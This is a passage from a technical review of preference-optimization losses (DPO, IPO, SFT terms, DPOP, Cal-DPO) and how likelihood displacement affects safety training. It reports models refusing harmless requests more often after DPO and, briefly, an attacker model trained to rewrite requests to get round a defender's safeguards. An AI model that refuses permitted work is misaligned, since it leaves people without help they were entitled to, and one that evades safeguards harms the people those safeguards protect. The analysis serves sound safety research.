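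The filter mostly kept pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores, as the theory predicts. But the judge had already labelled every response, so a developer could remove these pairs using the labels alone. Razin and colleagues didn't include a run on all the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which would have shown whether the CHES score adds anything to the labels.

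The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch of 32, so one epoch would give one update, compared with about 12 for the full data. Less training could by itself mean less damage, and no run used a random 5% of the pairs to check this. Some evidence goes against this explanation. Training on the pairs with two non-refusals still lowered refusal rates, even though there were at most about 110 of them, or four updates. Keeping more of the lowest-scoring pairs, up to 15% of the data, worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that refusals dropped again.

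The other two comparisons aren't perfectly even either. Razin and colleagues chose the weight of the SFT term based on refusal rates on the training prompts, which should have helped that method. The gold pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, but they also came from other models, and training on them used a fifth of the learning rate used for the original pairs, so their success can't be credited to the contrast alone.

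Filtering throws away most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, agree that similar pairs cause likelihood displacement but object that these pairs may still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update, without minimizing a preference loss on those pairs. They report higher-rated answers from several model families, including the newer Qwen3 and Gemma-3. For refusal training, though, the information in a pair of refusals is mostly about style, so discarding it does little harm.

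Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, selected pairs more directly. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to reason about safety before answering, then sampled several responses to each prompt. A judge scored how harmful each one was, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than a threshold. After ordinary DPO, the failure rate fell from 14.09% to 6.59% on plain harmful requests and from 7.59% to 1.45% on requests disguised with persuasion techniques. As in the SORRY-Bench experiment, the responses came from the model itself, but here DPO made the model safer. The clear contrast within each pair is a likely reason, although the model and its earlier training also differed.

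### How far the result reaches

The SORRY-Bench experiment used two small models from 2024, one benchmark and no data on helpfulness. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because developers have used DPO successfully for that purpose, including in Llama 3. This is plausible, because most everyday requests have many good answers, so probability that leaves one good answer can easily go to another.

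Success can also depend on when training stops. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with those of the model before DPO. By the second epoch, the trained model won well under half of the comparisons.

Later safety studies give mixed results on whether the lost probability weakens refusals. *Suan* (2026), a paper on a new loss for safety training, found that DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety training, sharply lowered the likelihood of chosen responses in Gemma-2. Yet both methods were among the best on harmlessness in results combined across models. Answer quality fell, however, and the models refused harmless requests more often, which suggests that some of the probability went to unnecessary refusals. At β = 0.01, which allows much larger departures from the reference model, DPO's safety also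 deteriorated.

Displaced probability can also go to responses that are safe but low quality. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After DPO, they still refused every harmful test request and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones. But raters scored 94–95% of the refusals as low quality, whereas 32–45% were of medium or high quality after supervised fine-tuning alone. The paper attributes this to DPO's relative objective, which rewards making a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer but doesn't reward fluency. The quality ratings don't show which texts lost probability, but a shift from fluent refusals to clumsy ones would produce this pattern.

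In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO raised some refusal rates and lowered others. The table lists the four models with direct measurements before and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, SFT to DPO | Harmless requests refused, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 92.3% to 88.1% | 16.5% to 16.3% |
| Llama | 92.8% to 96.2% | 22.0% to 31.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% to 86.1% | 22.6% to 17.9% |
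| Qwen 7B | 92.4% to 89.5% | 18.6% to 13.7% |

Three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, but the drops were 3–7 percentage points, far smaller than the 26 and 41 points in the SORRY-Bench experiment. Both Qwen models also refused fewer harmless requests, by a similar amount, and Llama refused more of both kinds. DPO seems to have changed how readily these models refuse requests in general. A developer who wanted fewer unnecessary refusals might welcome some of the drops, so the drops are weak evidence of catastrophic displacement.

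DPO can also fail to create refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The paper attributes the failure to a small data set and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. Sixteen requests are too few to rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 17%, but the gap between the training metrics and the behaviour is still large. This model had few refusals to lose, so its failure differs from that of the SORRY-Bench models, but the loss was misleading in both cases.

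Prolonged preference training can also damage a model's output more broadly. *ECHO* (2026) examined 17 model lineages for vocabulary collapse, a breakdown in the distribution over words, and traced it to an offset shared by many hidden vectors. Subtracting the resulting bias from the logits during generation reverses the collapse. In a collapsed model, displaced probability may go to text that is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

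### Reasoning and factual accuracy

Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. Several studies have found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Razin and colleagues suggest that catastrophic displacement is the cause, because almost any response that gains probability will be wrong. That is somewhat too strong, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways and the exact text in the training data can lose probability to another correct solution. But a harmless shift is clearly less likely than for an open question, which has many acceptable answers.

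For factual questions, the best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions. They counted high-confidence errors, defined as wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but the post-trained models still made more of these errors when both versions received the same plain prompts.

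Post-training includes much more than DPO, so these totals don't isolate its effect. The researchers' experiments with Mistral-7B come closer to doing so. Capping the margin cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO, which implies that widening the margin further contributes to them. The researchers measured the probability of wrong answers, not of the chosen responses, so the probability those wrong answers gained may have come from correct answers, other wrong answers or both.

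## What does identity preference optimization change?

Huang and colleagues added their ceiling on the margin to DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, builds a limit into the loss itself. When all the labels for a pair mark the same response as preferred, DPO's target margin is infinite, while IPO's is finite and set by its coefficient τ.

### From win rates to a target

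The derivation starts from an objective that covers both methods. Let the model in training produce a response y, and let an opponent y′ come from the distribution that produced the preference data. The objective is to maximize

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log odds, log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ equals the reward difference between y and y′. Averaging over opponents leaves y's reward minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective and hence DPO's optimum. But log odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% adds as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and a preference of 100% counts as infinite.

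IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The reward of a response is then its average win rate g(y), which cannot exceed 1, and the derivation no longer needs the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for the optimal model still applies, with g as the reward and τ in place of β:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/τ) / Z.

For two responses y and y′, Z cancels and the optimal log-ratio gap is

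h = [g(y) − g(y′)]/τ.

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1/τ.

Minimizing the squared difference between the model's gap h and this optimal one would require the win rates, which are unknown. Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference in win rates with a single label I, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise, and minimize the average of (h − I/τ)². This works because h is a term for y minus the same term for y′. When we expand the square, the labels for each response average to its win rate over many comparisons. The proof requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution.

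Each recorded pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With y_w first, the label is 1 and the gap is h. With y_l first, the label is 0 and the gap is −h. The average of the two terms is

½ · [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss for one pair, (h − 1/(2τ))². This loss is smallest when the gap h is 1/(2τ) nats.

If several raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose y_w, the target gap is 1/(2τ) for their labels and −1/(2τ) for the others. The gap that minimizes the loss is the average target over all the labels, (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table compares this gap with DPO's.

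| Raters choosing y_w | Best gap under IPO, τ = 0.1 | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.0 nats | 13.9 nats |
| 99% | 4.9 nats | 46 nats |
| 100% | 5.0 nats | infinite |

Under IPO, the target margin is nearly the same whether 99% or 100% of raters agree. A pair with only one label still gets the full 5-nat target, even if a larger group of raters would have split 80 to 20, but the resulting error is 2 nats, whereas under DPO it would be infinite.

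### A push that reverses

Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by τ, which doesn't move its minimum and makes the gradient −(1 − 2τh) · ∇h. The push, 1 − 2τh, is 1 at h = 0 and falls linearly to zero at h = 1/(2τ). Beyond that point it is negative, so training lowers the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO's push, β · σ(−βh), shrinks as h grows but stays positive.

A hinge loss lies between the two. *SLiC-HF* (2023) introduced one for human preference data, and *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes it in terms of the log-ratio gap as max(0, 1 − βh). Its push stays constant until βh reaches 1, then drops to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) replaces the 1 with an adjustable threshold. The next table shows each push as a percentage of its starting value, with τ and β both at 0.1.

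| Gap h (nats) | IPO | DPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| 7.5 | −50% | 64% | 100% |
| 15 | −200% | 36% | 0% |

When a model trains on a single pair in small steps, the gap between the two answers never passes IPO's target. The remaining distance halves at regular intervals of training time, whereas under DPO the gap keeps growing logarithmically. But training on other pairs can push the gap past the target. If training on similar requests has pushed the gap between a refusal and a dangerous answer past the target, to 7.5 nats, IPO's gradient pushes the model to make the dangerous answer more likely again relative to the refusal.

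Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, tested a guard against this kind of reversal. The guard makes the push almost zero for pairs beyond the target. Like IPO, their loss penalizes the squared distance between a gap and a fixed target, but it measures the gap differently and uses no reference model. After a correction for length, a Llama-3 model scored 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with the guard and 21.7% without it, compared with 24.0% before preference training. Pulling separated pairs back can clearly do damage, but the size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to IPO, since IPO scored 40.6% on the same model without a guard.

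Equal values of τ and β don't mean equal regularization. For small margins, DPO's loss is approximately

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8 = (m − 2)²/8 + constant,

a squared loss with its minimum at a margin of 2, or a gap of 2/β. IPO has the same minimum if τ = β/4. So early in training, DPO with β = 0.1 behaves like IPO with τ = 0.025 and a target of 20 nats, apart from a constant factor in the size of the steps. This may be part of the reason for the finding in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) that the two losses generally offer a similar trade-off between performance and divergence from the reference model.

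The constant factor affects the choice of learning rate. At τ = β = 0.1, IPO's initial push is 20 times DPO's. Many papers omit the factor τ in front of IPO's loss, which raises the ratio to 200. Adam cancels much of this difference, but a learning rate that suits one loss may still be wrong for the other.

### How much of H remains

In the toy example, the reference ratio of H to R is 0.5, so the ratio at IPO's target is 0.5 · e^(−1/(2τ)). The table gives the probabilities at the target when training can adjust the three logits separately.

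| τ | Target gap | H/R | R | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 0.30 | 0.698 | 0.212 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 5 nats | 0.0034 | 0.983 | 0.0033 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 50 nats | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ | above 0.9999 | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |

At τ = 0.1, H settles at about 0.34% of R's probability. At the same gap of 5 nats, DPO with β = 0.1 still has an example weight of 0.378, about three quarters of its starting value, and continues to push H down. It passes that gap after about 57 of the 7,600 steps it needs to reach a margin of 5. IPO therefore gives H a predictable floor but doesn't suppress it more strongly. At that floor, a billion answers to this request would include about 3.3 million copies of H and another 13 million of P.

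A developer can lower the floor by choosing τ = 0.01, which makes H negligible. But the target does not depend on how harmful H is, so the pair of summaries whose rejected version has a single clumsy sentence gets the same target of 50 nats. A τ small enough for dangerous answers therefore also lets the model move very far from its reference on questions of style.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves a related limit for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference model matches human preferences perfectly on some prompts but does poorly on others, then under fairly mild assumptions, minimizing the loss can't improve the model on the second group without making it worse on the first. This is because the loss applies the same regularization to both groups.

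They also confirm that with one label per pair, IPO's optimum still moves towards the reference model as τ grows, while DPO's does not. When the coefficient is very small, the two methods behave alike. In a test with three responses and a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, both put nearly all the probability on the best response, although the target preferences corresponded to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

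Hu, He and Wipf point out that, in practice, early stopping and other limits on training also keep DPO models related to their reference models, though they give less control than IPO's target does.

### Experiments with three and four actions

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with no prompt and only a few possible responses, or actions, each with its own logit. The simplest case, which can be solved by hand, has two actions. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and every rater prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first action a probability of 1, whereas IPO's gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

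They then trained on three actions, a, b and c, with one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They ran 18,000 steps of Adam and repeated every setting ten times. DPO always converged to choosing a, however large the coefficient τ was, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large.

This data set also shows that IPO's targets can conflict. If a leads b by the target of 1/(2τ) nats and b leads c by the same amount, then a leads c by twice the target. The best compromise puts a ahead of b, and b ahead of c, by two thirds of the target, which puts a ahead of c by four thirds. Since a's lead over c exceeds the target, the loss term for that pair pushes to shrink it. At τ = 1, the resulting probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

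Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of an action c that has never won a comparison to zero, while IPO lowers it only gradually as τ shrinks. But the data set printed for this test contains only two comparisons, both between a and b, with opposite outcomes. Neither loss would give c's logit any gradient on that data, so the printed data set is probably wrong. We would expect the reported pattern if c had lost a comparison.

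The other result comes from four actions with partly circular preferences. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth action, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to its 99% win rate against the second. But if all pairs are equally common, each action's predicted wins equal its actual wins at DPO's optimum, so DPO ranks actions by total win rate. The fourth action would then rank highest, with 2.25 expected wins in three comparisons, against 1.49 for the first. The 99% win rate therefore cannot explain DPO's choice by itself, though uneven sampling or incomplete training could.

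None of these experiments used a language model, so they test the claim about overfitting in a setting where responses share no parameters. Without shared parameters, most of the causes of likelihood displacement are also absent.

### IPO fixes a difference, not a probability

Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiments with IPO in place of DPO and report similar results, with chosen responses losing probability, sometimes to responses with the opposite meaning. Their theory predicts this because it covers any convex loss that depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and that, at the start of training, falls as this difference grows. The hinge loss also fits this description, except at the one point where it is not differentiable.

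Both models below have a gap of exactly 5 nats, so at τ = 0.1 both have an IPO loss of zero.

| | R (chosen) | H (rejected) | P (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.983 | 0.0033 | 0.013 |
| Model F | 0.100 | 0.0003 | 0.900 |

Model F gives a harmful answer nine times in ten, and nothing in the IPO loss pushes that rate down. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) makes the general point that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and the hinge loss as one family, and likewise finds that their regularization differs from the KL penalty in RLHF.

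The IPO paper's proof that the loss has a single optimum assumes that every response the reference model can give has a chance of appearing in the comparisons. An appendix drops this assumption by removing one of three actions from the comparisons, and shows that infinitely many models then minimize the loss. A real preference data set, with two responses for each prompt, is much closer to this example than to the case the theorem covers.

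For a single pair, both losses move the parameters in the direction ∇h and differ only in speed. With very small steps, DPO and IPO therefore pass through exactly the same models until IPO stops, so at a gap of 5 nats the chosen response has lost as much probability under IPO as under DPO.

Stopping early can still limit the damage. In the Pythia-410M run from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the gap reached 14.45 nats and the chosen responses lost 11.90 nats of log-probability. If that loss grew in proportion to the gap, stopping at a gap of 5 nats would have reduced it to about 4.1 nats. A probability would then have fallen by a factor of about 60 instead of about 150,000. This estimate is rough because the run trained on many pairs, which IPO would have weighted differently. Stopping early also wouldn't help if the harmful shift happened early, as it did when OLMo-1B's probability of "Yes" surged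 within five steps.

### Targets that vary between pairs

A single target suits some pairs better than others. Fan and colleagues reproduce results from β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for each batch. On pairs with a small difference in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. On pairs with a large difference, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, responds by first training a reward model to estimate each pair's margin, r. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

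w = σ(c · r)/σ(r),

where c is above 1 for small estimated margins and below 1 for large ones. With c = 2 and r = 0.5, the weight is 1.17. With c = 0.25 and r = 4, it is 0.74. When the reward model agrees with the label, w always lies between 0.5 and 2, so the adjustment is moderate. Rho describes it as changing the pair's target margin, which is true if the data contain labels in both directions. With one label, the loss still has no finite minimum and w changes only the speed.

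A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat versions trained with DPO, IPO and β-DPO at summarizing Reddit posts. But the weighting may be backwards for safety, because a refusal and a dangerous answer are likely to form an obvious pair with a large estimated margin, and such a pair gets less weight than a subtle choice between two summaries.

Fan and colleagues set one target ratio, ξ, for the whole data set. To compute the ratio for a pair of responses, they take the average log-probability per token of each response and divide the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum. Averages of −0.5 and −1 give a ratio of 0.33, and so do averages of −2 and −4, although the second difference is four times as large. The required gap in nats is therefore larger for less probable responses. They set ξ to a high percentile of the ratios before training, the 95th or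 the 99.9th depending on the data, so it depends on how far apart the model already places the responses, not on how serious a mistake would be.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* comes closest to encoding severity. It changes the loss for a pair to −log σ(βh − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. *AMaPO* (2025) describes this as a margin for each example, in contrast to IPO's single coefficient. The example weight becomes σ(Δ − βh). If the pair of R and H has an offset of 5 and β = 0.1, its weight starts at 0.993 instead of 0.5. At a gap of 50 nats, its weight is still 0.5, while ordinary DPO's has fallen to 0.0067.

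Whether the offset encodes severity depends on the scores. In a summarization experiment, the scores were human ratings of quality, and the offset raised the average win rate against human-written summaries. If the scores rated harm instead, dangerous answers would get a larger offset than clumsy ones. The offset doesn't create a floor, because with a single label per pair the loss keeps pushing the gap wider, however large it already is. A developer who wanted both a floor and sensitivity to severity could give IPO a separate target for each pair and make it larger for more harmful responses. This loss would still depend only on the gap, so it would not prevent likelihood displacement.

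### IPO in place of DPO

In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, IPO did worse than DPO on general instruction following in three of four settings. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO's length-corrected score was 35.9% against DPO's 40.2% with Llama-3; 40.6% against 51.9% with Llama-3 on data labelled by a stronger reward model; and 62.6% against 70.4% with Gemma-2. With Mistral, IPO scored slightly higher, at 22.3% against 20.3%.

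The closest test for safety is in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025). They trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrote requests to get round the defender's safeguards, and the defender learned to give safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each rewritten request, the defender produced two responses, and a judge model picked the better one. The defender then trained on this pair with either DPO's loss or IPO's squared loss. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is safer, and the last measures general usefulness.

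| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| IPO version | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |

Both versions were far safer than the original model, and neither was consistently better. Their learning curves were similar and stable.

This setup gives IPO little chance to show an advantage. The defender kept producing new responses, so training did not repeat the same pairs for many epochs, and DPO had little time to push toward its infinite targets. New responses also help limit displacement under either loss. If probability moved to a harmful answer like P, the defender would start to produce it, and the judge could reject it in a later pair. A fixed data set does not allow this correction, and Paulus and colleagues did not compare the two losses on one.

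## Does adding a term that protects the chosen response help?

Model E refuses 98% of the time and model F 10%, but they have the same IPO loss. A term that depends on the chosen response's probability would distinguish them. The simplest such term is the supervised fine-tuning loss. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model, and calibration methods set a level for both responses.

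### An SFT term outside the sigmoid

Adding an SFT term with coefficient α gives the loss

−log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w),

and its gradient is

∇loss = −[β · σ(−m) + α] · ∇log π(y_w) + β · σ(−m) · ∇log π(y_l).

The added term is outside the logistic function, so the example weight does not scale it. As *Rethinking DPO* points out, the coefficient on the chosen response approaches α as the margin grows, while the DPO part of the gradient vanishes. The term also distinguishes models C and D, which have the same DPO loss. With the term added and α = 0.1, the loss is 0.137 for C, which usually refuses, and 0.587 for D, which rarely does.

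For a single pair, write g_w and g_l again for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Under plain DPO, the chosen response loses probability when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². With the SFT term, it does so only when

g_w · g_l > [1 + α/(β · σ(−m))] · ‖g_w‖².

When α = β = 0.1, the factor in brackets rises from 3 at the start of training to about 150 at a margin of 5. The protection therefore gets stronger as the margin grows, although other training pairs can still push the chosen response down.

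The term can also raise the likelihood of the rejected response. In the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), one step of plain DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. The table shows the first step at β = 0.1 for different values of α, in the same units.

| α | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
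| 0.1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, the chosen and rejected responses both become more likely, and the model no longer separates the two. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by fine-tuning Llama-2-70B-chat on correct solutions to maths problems without any DPO loss. The incorrect solutions gained almost as much log-probability as the correct ones.

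### When raising R also drains P

When each response's logit can be adjusted separately, the SFT term raises R's logit by α · (1 − π(R)) and lowers every other response's logit by α times that response's probability. In the reference model, H has a probability of 0.3 and P has 0.1, so H's logit falls three times as fast as P's. In model D, P has a probability of 0.99 and H has almost none, so nearly all of the reduction is to P's logit. The term then does what a developer would want, because R can gain probability only by taking it from P.

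The SFT term does not suppress H any further. If the SFT term alone brought model D's refusal rate from 1% back to 90%, H's probability would roughly triple, from 1 × 10⁻¹¹ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This increase is harmless here, but it shows that suppressing H depends on the DPO loss or on parameters that the responses share.

A real model can give many other responses, including other refusals. Suppose R and a second refusal, S, each have a probability of 0.3, with H also at 0.3 and P at 0.1. The term now lowers S's logit three times as fast as P's, because it lowers the logits of the most likely alternatives fastest, whether or not they are safe. But in a real network, S would probably share enough wording with R to gain from the same update.

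The exact text of a long refusal is also so improbable that even a large gain in its log-probability takes hardly anything directly from P. The useful effect occurs token by token. If the refusal begins with "I" and the harmful answer with "Sure", raising the probability of "I" at the first position makes every answer that begins with "Sure" less likely. A harmful answer that begins "I can help with that" loses probability only where its wording departs from the refusal's. So an SFT term works best for safety when the chosen refusals differ from harmful answers early. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but helped less than filtering the pairs.

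### A derivation from missing data

The SFT term can look like a patch, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from uncertainty about responses that the data don't cover. No comparison involves P, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still give P far too high a reward. Their remedy is to look for the model that does best under a pessimistic reward. For each candidate model π, the reward r is the one that minimizes

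(preference loss of r) + η · [average r over π's responses − average r over chosen responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

This reward must fit the comparisons, but it is otherwise as low as possible on the candidate model's own responses relative to the chosen ones. The coefficient η sets how strong this pessimism is.

Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, the order of the two optimizations doesn't matter, so we can find the best model for a fixed reward first. That model is π* from the original derivation, for which the average reward minus the KL penalty equals β · log Z. The reward of a chosen response is β · log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] + β · log Z. Subtracting this reward from β · log Z leaves −β · log π*(y_w) plus a constant. The result is the DPO loss plus an SFT term with coefficient ηβ.

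Liu and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall in true reward relative to a target model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The data must cover the kinds of responses the target model gives, but need not cover every harmful alternative. This is more realistic than the full coverage that IPO's uniqueness proof requires. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and its conditions hold for convex sets of rewards, such as linear models, but not necessarily for neural networks.

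With one label for the pair of R and H, the combined loss is lowest when R has a probability of 1. This may be acceptable for a refusal, but for the pair of summaries it means that the model would always write the one summary in the data, although many others are just as good. The SFT term contains no reference model, so it does not limit this drift.

### How large the coefficient should be

*Rethinking DPO* warns that the result is sensitive to α. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, an SFT term that uses the log-probability of the whole response pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. Pang and colleagues used the same values but divided the SFT term by the response's length. For a response of 100 tokens, the SFT term then contributes 0.01 to the upward push, compared with 0.05 from the DPO loss at the start of training, and it becomes the larger of the two only when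 the margin passes 2.2.

Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005. By their formula, the SFT term starts at 1% of DPO's push on the chosen response and exceeds it once the margin passes about 5.3. Two papers that apparently use the same method can therefore protect the chosen response to very different degrees, and a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing β and the length convention.

### Results with an SFT term

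The strongest evidence comes from a 2024 study of reasoning tasks by Pang and colleagues. They sampled solutions from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired those that reached the correct answer with those that did not. For GSM8K (school maths problems), this gave about 55,000–60,000 pairs. They also used MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives accuracy in percent after one round of training.

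| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Running SFT before DPO was not a substitute for the added term. Three more rounds of the combined method raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. On GSM8K, the log-probability of chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the SFT term, as the formula suggests. On the other two tasks, it rose slightly even under plain DPO, yet the term still improved accuracy, so preventing displacement can't fully explain the benefit. On MATH, SFT alone achieved most of the gain over DPO, so learning from correct solutions may matter more there than protecting them from DPO.

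Pang and colleagues note that their pairs came mostly from the model itself, and that the term may be unnecessary when the responses come from elsewhere. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that performance got worse when the term was added to repeated rounds of DPO on multi-step maths problems, with the best model appearing in the second round. The paper attributes this to a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs, which is plausible because each round would make the model more confident in solutions it already tended to produce.

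For general chat, the gains were smaller. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, following the recipes of the Zephyr chat models. GPT-4 preferred the version with the SFT term to plain DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, but each figure comes from 150 examples, too few to rule out no difference. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores were 23.3% with the term and 21.2% without it for the first model, and 15.5% and 15.4% for the second. The term did raise the final log-probabilities of the chosen responses clearly above those under DPO, even where it hardly changed the ratings.

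### DPO-Positive puts the penalty inside

Pal and colleagues, who had produced displacement with nearly identical pairs, proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* gives the loss in a form equivalent to −log σ(m′), where

m′ = m − λβ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)])

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO. Below that level, differentiating gives

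∇loss = −β · σ(−m′) · [(1 + λ) · ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The penalty multiplies the upward push on the chosen response by 1 + λ, but the example weight still scales the whole expression, so the push fades as the pair separates. It fades later than DPO's push because the penalty also lowers the margin, which keeps the weight higher. The next table shows the coefficient on ∇log π(R) as H falls and the gap widens, with R fixed at 0.01, as in model D, and β = 0.1, α = 0.1 and λ = 5.

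| Gap h (nats) | DPO | DPO with an SFT term | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.307 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.101 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.0000045 | 0.100 | 0.00021 |

At a gap of 20 nats, DPOP protects R more strongly than the SFT term does. At 100 nats, its push on R is about 46 times DPO's but 1/500 of the SFT term's. DPOP also increases the downward push on H, from 0.012 to 0.051 at 20 nats, while the SFT term leaves it unchanged.

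*Rethinking DPO* correctly objects that the loss can still approach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero while the chosen response stays improbable. With λ = 5, a 6-nat drop in H offsets each nat that R falls below its reference level, so a low enough H can compensate for any fixed loss in R. The paper also argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero. That is true of the penalty's size but not of its effect on training, because the upward push is multiplied by 1 + λ as soon as the chosen response falls below its reference probability. If λ is large enough for the pair, the chosen response should stay near that level. DPOP prevents a decline, but unlike an SFT term, it gives the chosen response no extra push to rise further.

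*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) proposes an unrelated method with the same abbreviation. It keeps the DPO loss and penalizes a third response, the reference model's greedy output, when the model being trained still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The paper reports better AlpacaEval 2 scores than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. In safety training, if the reference model already refuses, its greedy output would usually be a refusal, so the penalty could fall on the behaviour the developer wants to keep. The paper leaves open how to recognize greedy responses worth preserving.

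### Fixing the absolute levels

*Cal-DPO* sets a target for each response. Let a = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] and b = log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)], so that h = a − b. The loss is

−log σ(h) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, the two squared terms are smallest when the chosen response has gained 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 5. The upward push on log π(y_w) is σ(−h) + 2 · (1/(2β) − a), which starts at 10.5. The squared term accounts for 10 of this, so the method is mostly regression towards the two targets, with a little preference loss added. The push on the rejected response reverses near its target, much as IPO's does.

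Expanding the squares makes the relation to IPO exact:

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² = ½ · (h − 1/β)² + ½ · (a + b)².

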